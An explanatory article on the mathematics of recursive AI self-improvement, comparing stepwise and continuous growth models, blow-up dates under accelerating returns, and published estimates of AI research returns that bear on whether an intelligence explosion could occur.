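# Exponential and Geometric Growth in Self-Improving Systems, and What the Difference Means for an Intelligence Explosion

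## Self-improvement as a feedback loop

A self-improving system helps improve itself or build a successor that takes over its work. Most people who write about such systems focus on artificial intelligence, because AI now does part of the research needed to build better AI. They call the process recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion when it makes AI capability rise very rapidly. How the process unfolds depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long each round takes. Researchers have described it with equations for continuous growth and with equations for growth in steps, and the two do not always give the same answer.

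### From one machine to a sequence

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

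An intelligence explosion requires more than one better machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: system 1 builds system 2, system 2 builds system 3, and each is better than the last at building systems. Good clearly had this in mind, since he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

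In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument for an intelligence explosion as a sequence of systems. AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than any human, and AI₀ is its maker, human or artificial. From AI₁ on, each system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the margin by which AI₁ exceeded AI₀. If every system does what it is capable of, the sequence reaches intelligence far beyond the human level. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this assumption is the best target for opponents, since past some point a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next system, then 2.5%, and so on.

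Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers offers as an example, and the sequence starts at the human level. If each system is 10% better than the last, the sequence passes a hundred times the human level in 49 steps. If each system adds a fixed amount equal to a tenth of the starting level, reaching that mark takes 990 steps. If the 10% gain halves at each step, as in Chalmers's example, the sequence can run forever without rising more than about 21% above the human level. In all three cases every system builds a better one, so Good's premise alone does not settle whether an intelligence explosion occurs.

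### One pass of the loop

For present AI, the loop involves a whole laboratory. Each pass begins when a person or an AI system proposes a change, such as a new algorithm for adjusting a neural network during training or a different mix of training data. The researchers test the proposal on a small scale, since a full training run is expensive. They then train a new model with the changes that passed. Training usually starts with pretraining, a long phase in which the network learns from a very large body of data, followed by further training on particular kinds of task. Finally, the laboratory uses the new model in its own research, to write code and run experiments for the next pass.

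The loop closes only at that last stage, so a new model contributes nothing to the feedback if nobody uses it to make its successor, even if it is a great commercial success. For the same reason, a generation, meaning one complete pass of the loop, need not coincide with a product release. A company might release two models within a single pass, or run several passes before releasing anything.

AI already takes part in several of these stages. In what Ord calls minor examples of partial automation, researchers have used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training, design a more efficient method of multiplying matrices (the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time), help write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments that improve AI systems bit by bit. Ord applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to the entire range from humans doing almost all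 of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The feedback is weaker when AI does only a small share of the work, because a better AI then changes the next pass only a little.

At the far end of that range, people are no longer involved. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a company with an internal model that is better at improving AI than its own top researchers. The company would have a strong incentive to hand the research over to the model. She roughly estimates that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so the company could run many copies at once.

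There is also more than one loop. Ord's list includes AI that

- develops new tools and processes for making faster chips,
- designs better chips for existing factories,
- makes pretraining more efficient, so that the next model arrives sooner,
- changes pretraining so that the next model is more capable,
- fine-tunes its own weights, the numbers a network learns in training,
- modifies its harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools.

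Changing a harness requires no new training, while a new chip must first be manufactured. Ord says the steps in many of these loops could take months or years, and stresses that none of the loops is instantaneous.

### Capability, gain and time

Capability, written A, is whatever quantity the loop raises. In this example, it is software efficiency, the amount of research work a system does with a fixed amount of computing. A laboratory starts with a system at A = 100. Six months later, it has built a successor at A = 125 and put it to work on the next round. That completes one generation, so the generation time, T, is six months, and the gain per generation, g, is 25/100, or 0.25. Each new value is (1 + g) times the last, so if nothing about the loop changes, capability rises over two years from 100 to 125, 156, 195 and then 244.

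The doubling time, D, is how long capability takes to double, and Ord computes it from the other two quantities:

D = T / log₂(1 + g)

With these numbers, the doubling time D is 6 / 0.322, or about 18.6 months. This figure comes from a smooth curve drawn through the steps. The laboratory is at 195 from month 18 until month 24 and then jumps to 244, so it never has a system at exactly 200.

The doubling time also combines the length of each pass with the gain per pass, which can change separately. The laboratory could bring its doubling time down to 9.3 months by finishing each pass in three months instead of six, with the same 25% gain. Or it could keep the six-month pass and raise the gain to about 56%. Someone who knows only the doubling time cannot tell a fast loop with small gains from a slow loop with large ones. This is why Ord insists on treating the generation time as a separate quantity.

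Efficiency is a convenient choice for A because "25% more" clearly means a quarter more work from the same machines. Several recent economic models also use it, but Ord objects that they then describe an explosion in efficiency or labour and leave the growth of intelligence itself unmodelled. Intelligence is much harder to quantify. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A percentage gain in "capability" therefore means little unless we know which quantity has risen.

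### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time. Exponential growth is continuous, and its rate is always proportional to the present size. This means dA/dt = kA, so A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value and k is a constant. Geometric growth happens in steps and multiplies the previous value by the same ratio, 1 + g, at each step, so after n steps A = A₀(1 + g)ⁿ. The laboratory's steady 25% growth is geometric. Super-exponential growth is any growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. It can be continuous or stepped, and the example in the table is stepped. All four examples start at 100 and reach 200 after one year.

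| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 1½ | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 100 a year, smoothly | 100 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Exponential | doubles every year, smoothly | 100 | 200 | 283 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Geometric | doubles at the end of each year | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Super-exponential | multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5, at year's end | 100 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 2,400 | 12,000 |

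All of these examples have the same values at the start and at year 1. The exponential and geometric examples match at the end of every year and differ only in between, when the exponential curve rises smoothly and the geometric one stays flat until its next jump.

The definition of super-exponential growth also needs the word "eventually", because such growth can trail a fast exponential for years. An exponential that grows tenfold every year is far ahead of the super-exponential example at year 4 and stays ahead until year 21. Growth is super-exponential if its proportional rate keeps rising past every fixed level, regardless of how fast it is at any given moment.

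In everyday speech, people call any fast growth "exponential", but exponential growth can be slow. A savings account at 1% interest, compounded continuously, grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double, while the last row of the table grows very fast and is not exponential. People use "geometric" even more loosely. Many writers treat it as a synonym for "exponential", and mathematicians often use "exponential" for both smooth curves and sequences of steps. Ord describes generation times that halve with each pass as shrinking "exponentially", although strictly they form a geometric sequence. This loose usage is harmless as long as the ratio between successive steps stays constant.

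The term "intelligence explosion" is loose in a different way, since it does not identify a particular row of the table. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years, with AI automating most research and development. Of the respondents, 53% thought this was at least 50% likely. A shift from slow exponential growth to exponential growth more than ten times faster would meet that definition without reaching infinity in a finite time.

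### Curve or staircase

Feedback in the physical world often comes in steps too short to notice. Ord's example is a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The sound takes time to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second if the microphone is 30 metres away. People often do not hear these steps, and engineers can usually treat the rise as smooth. Differential equations like dA/dt = kA are the standard tool for feedback loops in physics, engineering and economics, and most recent models of recursive self-improvement are built from them.

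In AI research a step can last months, and the improved system cannot contribute to its own successor until that step is finished. A differential equation leaves out this wait and treats every gain, however small, as speeding up further gains at once. When the rate of gain is constant, it matters little whether one models the loop as a smooth curve or a series of steps, because a curve can be fitted to match the steps at the end of every generation. When gains accelerate, the choice matters because a smooth equation can reach infinity by a finite date, which a series of steps of fixed length never can.

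## Constant gains: when steps and smooth curves agree

Suppose every pass of the feedback loop takes the same time and raises capability by the same proportion. Capability then follows the geometric formula, A(n) = A(0)(1 + g)ⁿ, and the exponential formula, A(t) = A(0)e^(kt), agrees with it if k has the right value. Pass number n ends at time nT, so the curve meets the staircase at the end of every pass if e^(knT) equals (1 + g)ⁿ. Taking natural logarithms (logarithms to base e, about 2.718) of both sides and dividing by nT gives

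k = ln(1 + g) / T.

The number of passes has dropped out, so a single k fits the whole staircase.

### How far apart the two can get

Suppose a laboratory's systems improve by 50% every six months. Capability grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year, and k is 0.405 divided by half a year, or about 0.81 a year. If the first system's capability is 100, the curve reaches 122 after three months and almost 150 a day before the six months are up, while the laboratory is still using the system at 100. When the successor arrives, the laboratory's capability jumps to 150 and matches the curve again.

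The same thing happens in every pass, so the gap never exceeds a factor of 1.5, however long growth continues. After ten years, the curve and the staircase both stand at 3,325 times the starting level. The staircase reaches any given level less than six months after the curve does. Shifting the curve three months later, so that it runs through the middle of the steps, reduces the largest gap to a factor of about 1.22 in either direction.

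The gap can reach a factor of 1 + g, so it grows with the size of the steps. A laboratory that made one tenfold jump every 34 months would have the same k of 0.81, but its smooth curve could be almost ten times too high just before a jump. The staircase is the better model for finding which system exists in a particular month.

### The same percentage in both models

Skipping the conversion causes a much larger error. If we treat 50% every six months as 100% a year and set k = 1 in the continuous equation, we get growth of about 22,000 times over ten years instead of 3,325.

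*Geometric and Exponential Population Models* (2020), a chapter of an ecology textbook, has an example with slower growth. A population that grows by 10% in yearly steps doubles in 7.27 years, while one that grows continuously at a rate of 0.1 a year doubles in 6.93 years. The 7.27 years, like the 18.6 months given earlier for the laboratory, comes from a smooth curve through the steps.

The difference comes from compounding, in which earlier gains increase later ones. If a nominal rate of 100% a year takes effect in m equal steps, capability grows by a factor of (1 + 1/m)^m in a year, which approaches e as m increases.

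| Gains take effect | Gain each time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | 2.00 times | 1,024 times |
| Every six months | 50% | 2.25 times | 3,325 times |
| Quarterly | 25% | 2.44 times | 7,523 times |
| Monthly | 8.3% | 2.61 times | 14,841 times |
| Daily | 0.27% | 2.71 times | 21,727 times |
| Continuously | – | 2.72 times | 22,026 times |

Compounding quarterly instead of yearly multiplies the ten-year result by more than seven, while compounding continuously instead of daily adds less than 2%. A continuous model that uses an unconverted rate therefore overstates growth only slightly if the loop runs once a day, but greatly if it runs once a year.

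The error increases with the gain per pass. Using g in place of ln(1 + g) makes the growth rate 0.5% too high when each pass adds 1%, 12% too high when each pass adds 25%, and 44% too high when each pass doubles capability. Because the error is in the exponent, the overestimate of capability grows with every pass.

### Gains that take effect late

Steps are one way to represent the wait between doing research and using its results. Ord also describes a smooth alternative, the delayed differential equation, in which the rate of improvement depends on what capability was some time ago. With constant proportional gains it reads

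dA/dt = kA(t − T).

This would suit a laboratory that releases small improvements every day, each resulting from work its systems did a time T earlier. If k is 1 per year and T is one year, the equation becomes dA/dt = A(t − 1).

To find how fast such a process grows, try a solution of the form A(t) = Ce^(st), where C is a constant and s is the unknown growth rate. The left side of the equation becomes sCe^(st) and the right side becomes kCe^(s(t − T)). Dividing both by Ce^(st) leaves

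s = ke^(−sT).

The unknown s appears on both sides, so ordinary algebra does not isolate it, but trial and error soon finds it. With k and T both equal to 1, a guess of s = 0.5 makes the right side 0.61, which is higher than the guess, and a guess of 0.6 makes it 0.55, which is lower. The two sides are equal at about s = 0.567. In general, s = W(kT)/T, where W is the Lambert W function and W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. The equation also has complex solutions, but their contribution to the growth soon becomes negligible beside e^(st).

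At a rate of 0.567 a year, capability grows roughly 290-fold each decade. Growth in the first decade can differ a little, depending on how capability changed beforehand. If capability had stayed at 1 for the previous year, it would reach 2 after one year, 3.5 after two and 6.17 after three. The yearly ratios would be 2, 1.75 and 1.762, already close to the long-run value of 1.763. Over the first ten years, capability would grow about 327-fold.

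This smooth process grows more slowly than yearly steps, which give 1,024 times in ten years, because its work takes longer on average to take effect. In the stepwise model, all of a year's work takes effect at the end of that year, so the delay is almost twelve months for work done in January, hardly anything for work done in December, and about six months on average. In the delayed model, the delay is always a full year. If it is six months instead, s is 0.70, very close to the 0.69 of yearly steps. The slower growth is therefore mostly due to the average delay, and it matters much less whether the results arrive continuously or all at once.

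How much a delay matters depends on the product kT, which is roughly the proportional gain that would accumulate during the delay. At k = 0.1 a year, a one-year delay lowers the growth rate only from 0.1 to 0.091. At k = 10, the same delay lowers it from 10 to about 1.75. If results take a year to arrive, making the research ten times as productive, from k = 1 to k = 10, only about triples the growth rate.

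### Separate and overlapping generations

Population biologists have reason to distinguish the two kinds of model because organisms differ in when they reproduce. Geometric equations describe populations with separate generations. An ecology exercise from Oxford University Press uses the example of annual plants, which germinate, flower, set seed and die within a year, with a new generation growing from the seed the next year. The notes for the University of Idaho's *WLF 448*, a course on fish and wildlife populations, also list salmon among the organisms that breed once and die. Where individuals breed repeatedly and live alongside their offspring, the generations overlap, and the Oxford exercise recommends exponential equations.

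Ecologists write λ for 1 + g and r for k, usually with a time step of one year, so they write the conversion as r = ln λ. *Geometric and Exponential Population Models* recommends the stepwise model for populations with a common breeding season.

Andrew Tyre, a professor of wildlife ecology, wants ecologists to stop teaching the distinction. In *Geometric vs. Exponential growth models*, he calls it a "zombie idea" and reports finding it in five of the ten ecology textbooks on his shelves. Deer populations are supposed to grow geometrically because deer give birth in one short season, but deer die throughout the year. Continuous births are supposed to make aphid growth exponential, but aphids' birth and death rates vary greatly with age, which the exponential equation leaves out. If a modeller followed aphids hour by hour, their births would also look like separate pulses. Tyre concludes that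 the difference is mathematical and has no ecological importance, because a modeller can use continuous rates to calculate a stepwise model that makes identical predictions.

That is the conversion formula, and Tyre is right at the end of each step. Teaching notes from NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, likewise describe geometric growth as exponential growth in discrete time. Both kinds of growth give a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic vertical scale. But Tyre notes in a footnote that his equivalence holds only for density-independent models, in which the growth rate per individual does not depend on population size. For a self-improving system, the corresponding condition is that the proportional gain stays the same at every level of capability.

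AI laboratories could fall on either side of the biologists' distinction between separate and overlapping generations. A laboratory that retires each model as soon as its successor is ready has separate generations, like a field of annual plants. If it also changes the software around its models every few weeks, while a new pretraining run takes months, its generations overlap and differ in length, so a single generation time T does not describe them well.

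### The number of offspring and their timing

The equation that handles offspring at different ages bears the names of Leonhard Euler and Alfred Lotka. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, derive it from two observations about a population of females. Let b(t) be the number of births per year at time t, and let n(a) be the rate at which females produce daughters at age a, averaged over everyone born, including those who have died by then. The females now aged a were born a years ago, so adding up their daughters over all ages gives today's births:

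b(t) = ∫ b(t − a) n(a) da.

The second observation is that if the population grows steadily at rate s, births a years ago were lower than today's by a factor of e^(−sa). Substituting b(t)e^(−sa) for b(t − a) and cancelling b(t) from both sides leaves the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = ∫ e^(−sa) n(a) da.

The factor e^(−sa) gives less weight to a daughter born later, because the population has grown in the meantime and she is a smaller share of it. When births happen only at certain ages, a sum replaces the integral. For instance, two daughters at age 1 give 1 = 2e^(−s), so s = ln 2, or about 0.693.

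| Daughters per female | Mean age of mother at birth | Growth rate, s | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at age 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 1,024 times |
| Three at age 2 | 2 | 0.549 | 243 times |
| One at age 1, one at age 3 | 2 | 0.382 | 46 times |
| Two at age 2 | 2 | 0.347 | 32 times |

Two early daughters produce faster growth than three late ones, and it would take four at age 2 to match that growth. In both of the last two rows, each female has two daughters at an average age of 2, yet the population grows faster when one daughter comes early and the other late. Wallinga and Lipsitch explain that the same effect occurs in epidemics, where infections take the place of births, because the extra cases that descend from early infections more than make up for the cases that late infections delay.

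The delayed process of the previous pages is also a population of this kind. Its members never die, and each produces offspring at rate k from age T onward. The Euler–Lotka equation then becomes 1 = (k/s)e^(−sT), which is the earlier equation for s.

For epidemics, the total number of offspring becomes the reproductive number R, the number of people a typical case infects, and T becomes the mean interval between one infection and the next. R describes spread from one generation to the next, but as *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* points out, it gives no information about how fast an outbreak grows over time. To work that out, epidemiologists also need the intervals, and Wallinga and Lipsitch show that two common formulas differ only in the distribution of intervals they assume. R = e^(sT) if all intervals equal T, and R = 1 + sT if they follow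 an exponential distribution, with many short intervals and a few very long ones.

With R = 2 and T = 1 year, the first formula gives a growth rate of 0.69, which corresponds to yearly doubling, and the second gives 1.00, which corresponds to continuous growth at a nominal 100%. Setting k = g/T in a continuous model therefore amounts to assuming that many generations are much shorter than the average. This assumption could be defended with evidence of such a spread, but it is wrong for a laboratory whose passes all take about six months.

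There are intermediate cases. Epidemiologists most often describe the intervals with gamma distributions, according to *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, and Plus Magazine gives the relation that follows from them. With m for the parameter that sets how tightly the intervals cluster, it becomes

R = (1 + sT/m)^m.

This has the same form as the compounding formula. Setting m = 1 gives exponentially distributed intervals, and as m grows, the result approaches the formula for equal intervals.

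The choice of formula can greatly change the estimate of R. For hepatitis C, Wallinga and Lipsitch cite a growth rate of 0.096 a year and a mean interval of about 20 years, for which one formula gives an R of 2.9 and the other 6.8. The difference is smaller for influenza. With the median growth rate in American cities in 1918, 0.20 a day, and a mean interval of 2.85 days from a study of Japanese households, the two formulas give 1.57 and 1.77. The intervals observed in those households give 1.73, close to the 1.77 for equal intervals, because most of them were within about a day of the mean.

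The same calculation works for research. Suppose again that every 100 units of capability produce 150 in the next generation, after an average of six months. If all 150 arrive at six months, the growth rate is 0.81 a year, and capability multiplies by 2.25 each year. If half arrive after three months and half after nine, the growth rate is 0.86 and capability multiplies by 2.35 each year, although the gain per generation and the average generation time are the same.

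### Why the kind of growth stays the same

Growth stays exponential under all of these changes. In every stepped, smooth, delayed or spread-out model here, doubling capability at all earlier times doubles everything that follows. Once growth has settled down, capability multiplies by the same factor each year. A longer delay makes that factor smaller, but even a ten-year delay in dA/dt = A(t − 10) leaves steady exponential growth, at about 0.17 a year. Choosing wrongly between steps and curves can put a forecast off by a factor of twenty after a decade, as the compounding table shows, but it cannot produce a finite date at which capability becomes infinite. This holds only while the proportional gain stays constant. If the gain rises with capability, doubling capability more than doubles what follows, and no single k can match the staircase.

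## Accelerating gains in continuous time

Gains accelerate when the proportional growth rate rises along with capability. The simplest equation for this puts an exponent on capability:

dA/dt = kA^p.

When capability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. If p = 1, the speed also doubles, so growth is exponential. If p = 1.2, the speed is multiplied by 2.3, and the proportional growth rate, kA^(p − 1), rises by 15% with every doubling of capability. If p = 0.5, the speed is multiplied by only 1.41, and the proportional growth rate falls by 29% with every doubling.

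### The blow-up date

Moving everything that contains A to the left gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. For any p other than 1, integrating from the start to time t gives

A(t)^(1 − p) = A(0)^(1 − p) − k(p − 1)t.

When p is below 1, the right side increases forever and capability eventually grows like t^(1/(1 − p)). This is a straight line at p = 0, t² at p = 0.5 and t^1000 at p = 0.999. Every exponential eventually overtakes all of these curves, including t^1000.

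When p is above 1, the right side falls at a constant speed and reaches zero at

t* = A(0)^(1 − p) / (k(p − 1)).

The left side is now 1/A^(p − 1), which can be zero only if A is infinite, so t* is the blow-up date. The examples below all have k = 1 and A(0) = 1, so they all start with a proportional growth rate of 100% a year.

| p | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 4 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
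| 0.5 | 2.25 | 5.06 | 9 | none |
| 1 | 2.72 | 12.2 | 54.6 | none |
| 1.05 | 2.79 | 14.4 | 86.7 | year 20 |
| 1.2 | 3.05 | 32 | 3,125 | year 5 |

In the first year the last three rows are hard to tell apart. Halfway to its blow-up date, the curve with p = 1.2 is still less than three times as high as the exponential. It passes a thousand after 3.74 years, a million after 4.68 and a billion after 4.92. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, which is 87% for p = 1.2. The first three doublings take 7.8, 6.8 and 5.9 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes five years in total.

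The blow-up date t* depends only on p and the initial proportional growth rate, and equals 1 divided by the product of that rate and p − 1. The laboratory that began with 50% gains every six months had an initial rate of 0.81 a year. If its returns exponent p were 1.2, the blow-up date in a continuous model would be 6.2 years away.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. People who use these models typically think the equation will stop holding at some point before t*, for example because capability has an upper limit. The equation can still be useful until then. With p = 1.2, capability reaches a billion times its starting level four weeks before the end of the five years, so an equation that fails in the last month could still have been right about nearly all of the rise.

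### Where the exponent comes from

Economists often use equations of this kind in theories of long-run growth. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the growth rate of the human population over the past million years had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2.

For research, several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

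dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The power of A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than any exponential. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had too.

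AI changes the equation because better software increases L. Suppose that AI does all the research, that A is software efficiency, and that the amount of computing, C, stays fixed. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β),

so p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. (A mixture of human and AI labour makes the model only slightly more complicated, Ord notes, and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built one in 2025.)

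Nobody can observe p directly, since AI does not yet do all the research. But the same two parameters, λ and β, determine how much progress human researchers make. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n and efficiency at a steady rate s. In Jones's equation, the proportional growth rate of efficiency is δL^λ A^(−β). For this to stay constant, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so λn = βs and s/n = λ/β. Cumulative research also grows at rate n in the long run, so each time it doubles, efficiency doubles λ/β times. This ratio is the research returns, r. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, so r > 1 and p > 1 are the same condition.

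The two numbers are still on different scales. Rearranging gives p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). If researchers never get in each other's way (λ = 1), an r of 2 corresponds to a p of 1.5. In this model, p stays below 2 however large r is.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number of papers needed instead rises by half each time, the second doubling needs three papers and takes 1.5 months. Every doubling then takes 75% as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but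 the workforce doubles every time, so progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

### Estimates of research returns

Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates of r from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch compared the growth in training efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. The median estimate of r was 1.4, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.8 and 2.4. Central estimates for other fields were 0.8 (computer chess), 1.1 (linear programming), 1.6 (the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs) and 3.5 (programs that solve logical satisfiability problems). For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get an r of about 4 by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, but they put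 little trust in that figure.

They then adjust these numbers twice. Training efficiency leaves out both later improvements, such as fine-tuning, and new abilities. Including each of these might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, which let researchers run more and larger experiments and find algorithms that only work at a larger scale. If computing power stopped growing, progress might be much harder, so they lower the range to between about 0.5 and 2.

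Outcomes vary widely across that range. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes one month, the starting point Eth and Davidson use for their examples. At r = 0.5, p is 0 and growth is linear, so after a year software is 13 times as good as at the start. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Progress can therefore be very fast for a year even though an r below 1 rules out acceleration. At r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the blow-up date is less than three and a half months away.

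There is also no reason for r to stay the same. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed amount of hardware can do. An explosion would continue until r dropped below 1. How long that takes depends on how much room for improvement is left when AI first takes over the research, and they see no good reason to think software will already be close to its limit at that point.

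### Doubts about the labour equation

The step from L to CA treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of equally good researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. Its model therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency gains are like adding AI researchers, while capability gains let those researchers do new kinds of tasks. An estimate of r based on efficiency alone therefore leaves out the feedback from capability gains.

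In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) questions the assumption that λ is constant. If it is, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so a large enough team could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. It will not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join its staff, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones.

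Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a laboratory can use at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the ceiling. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual threshold for r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Historical estimates of r cannot distinguish these cases because, in Trammell's view, past research was usually limited by a shortage of researchers rather than by this ceiling. In his model, an explosion still requires r to be at least 1, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to guarantee it.

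### Loops that feed each other

Other models make an explosion easier by including more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can help software research, and better software can help design chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so software need not pass the threshold alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

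How the loops add up is easiest to see in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which states the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the core loop is

(elasticity of algorithmic progress to AI capability × elasticity of capability to algorithms) / (1 − elasticity of progress to algorithms).

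In Jones's equation with L = CA, the numerator is λ × 1 and the denominator is 1 − (1 − β), so the strength is λ/β, which is r again. The economic loops, through which AI earns money that is spent on computing and data, add further terms. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1, so a core loop with a strength of 0.8 would be enough if the economic loops contributed 0.3. The disadvantage is that including the economic loops requires estimates of five more elasticities.

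Loops can also run between laboratories. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 units at the other, which copies some of its methods. Neither laboratory could sustain growth alone, but together they produce 1.1 units for every unit in the previous round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives this result for any number of linked laboratories. It uses a reproduction number like the R of epidemics, with a threshold above which a small improvement sets off a growing series of others. Crossing that threshold is a weaker condition than reaching infinity by a finite date.

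Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's report, has estimated the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts it at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software, the loop people discuss most often, has the lowest probability, but these estimates don't measure how quickly a loop would accelerate, and software can change fastest.

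### Moravec's equations

All of these models use power laws, and faster-than-exponential growth under a power law always has a blow-up date. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that this does not hold for some other equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) lets W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, V = e^W, as when a better sorting algorithm and a better circuit each halve the time a task takes. If people add to knowledge at a constant rate, speed then grows exponentially, as computer hardware has under Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and dV/dt = V², which is a power law with p = 2.

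He considered this too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and tried weaker assumptions. V = e^√W and even V = W² still gave a singularity, which disappeared only at V = W, where growth is exponential. Moravec had expected no singularity between V = W and V = W², but he could not solve the equations there. He guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast to compute.

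Four years later he had the solution. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n. The equation dx/dt = x^((n + 1)/n), starting from x = 1, has the solution

x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. The exponents 1.2 and 1.05 in the earlier table are n = 5 and n = 20. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1 and the blow-up date moves further away, but it never disappears while the exponent is above 1.

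Moravec then replaced the extra power with a logarithm, which grows more slowly than any power:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x), with the solution x(t) = e^(e^t − 1).

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. It outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

Double exponential growth is also extremely fast. Moravec's double exponential and the power law with p = 1.2 both start at 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year. After two and a half years, the power law is at 32 and the double exponential is at about 72,000. The power law overtakes it only in the last 25 millionths of a second before the end of year 5, when both are at about 10^64. If a limit stopped growth below that level, the double exponential would reach it first.

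### When growth reaches infinity

Ord's paper, which appeared in August 2026, generalises Moravec's result to dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive from A(0) upwards. At capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A(0) to infinity.

A reaches infinity at the time given by the integral, or never if the integral is infinite. For f(A) = kA^p with p above 1, the integral gives the earlier formula for t*.

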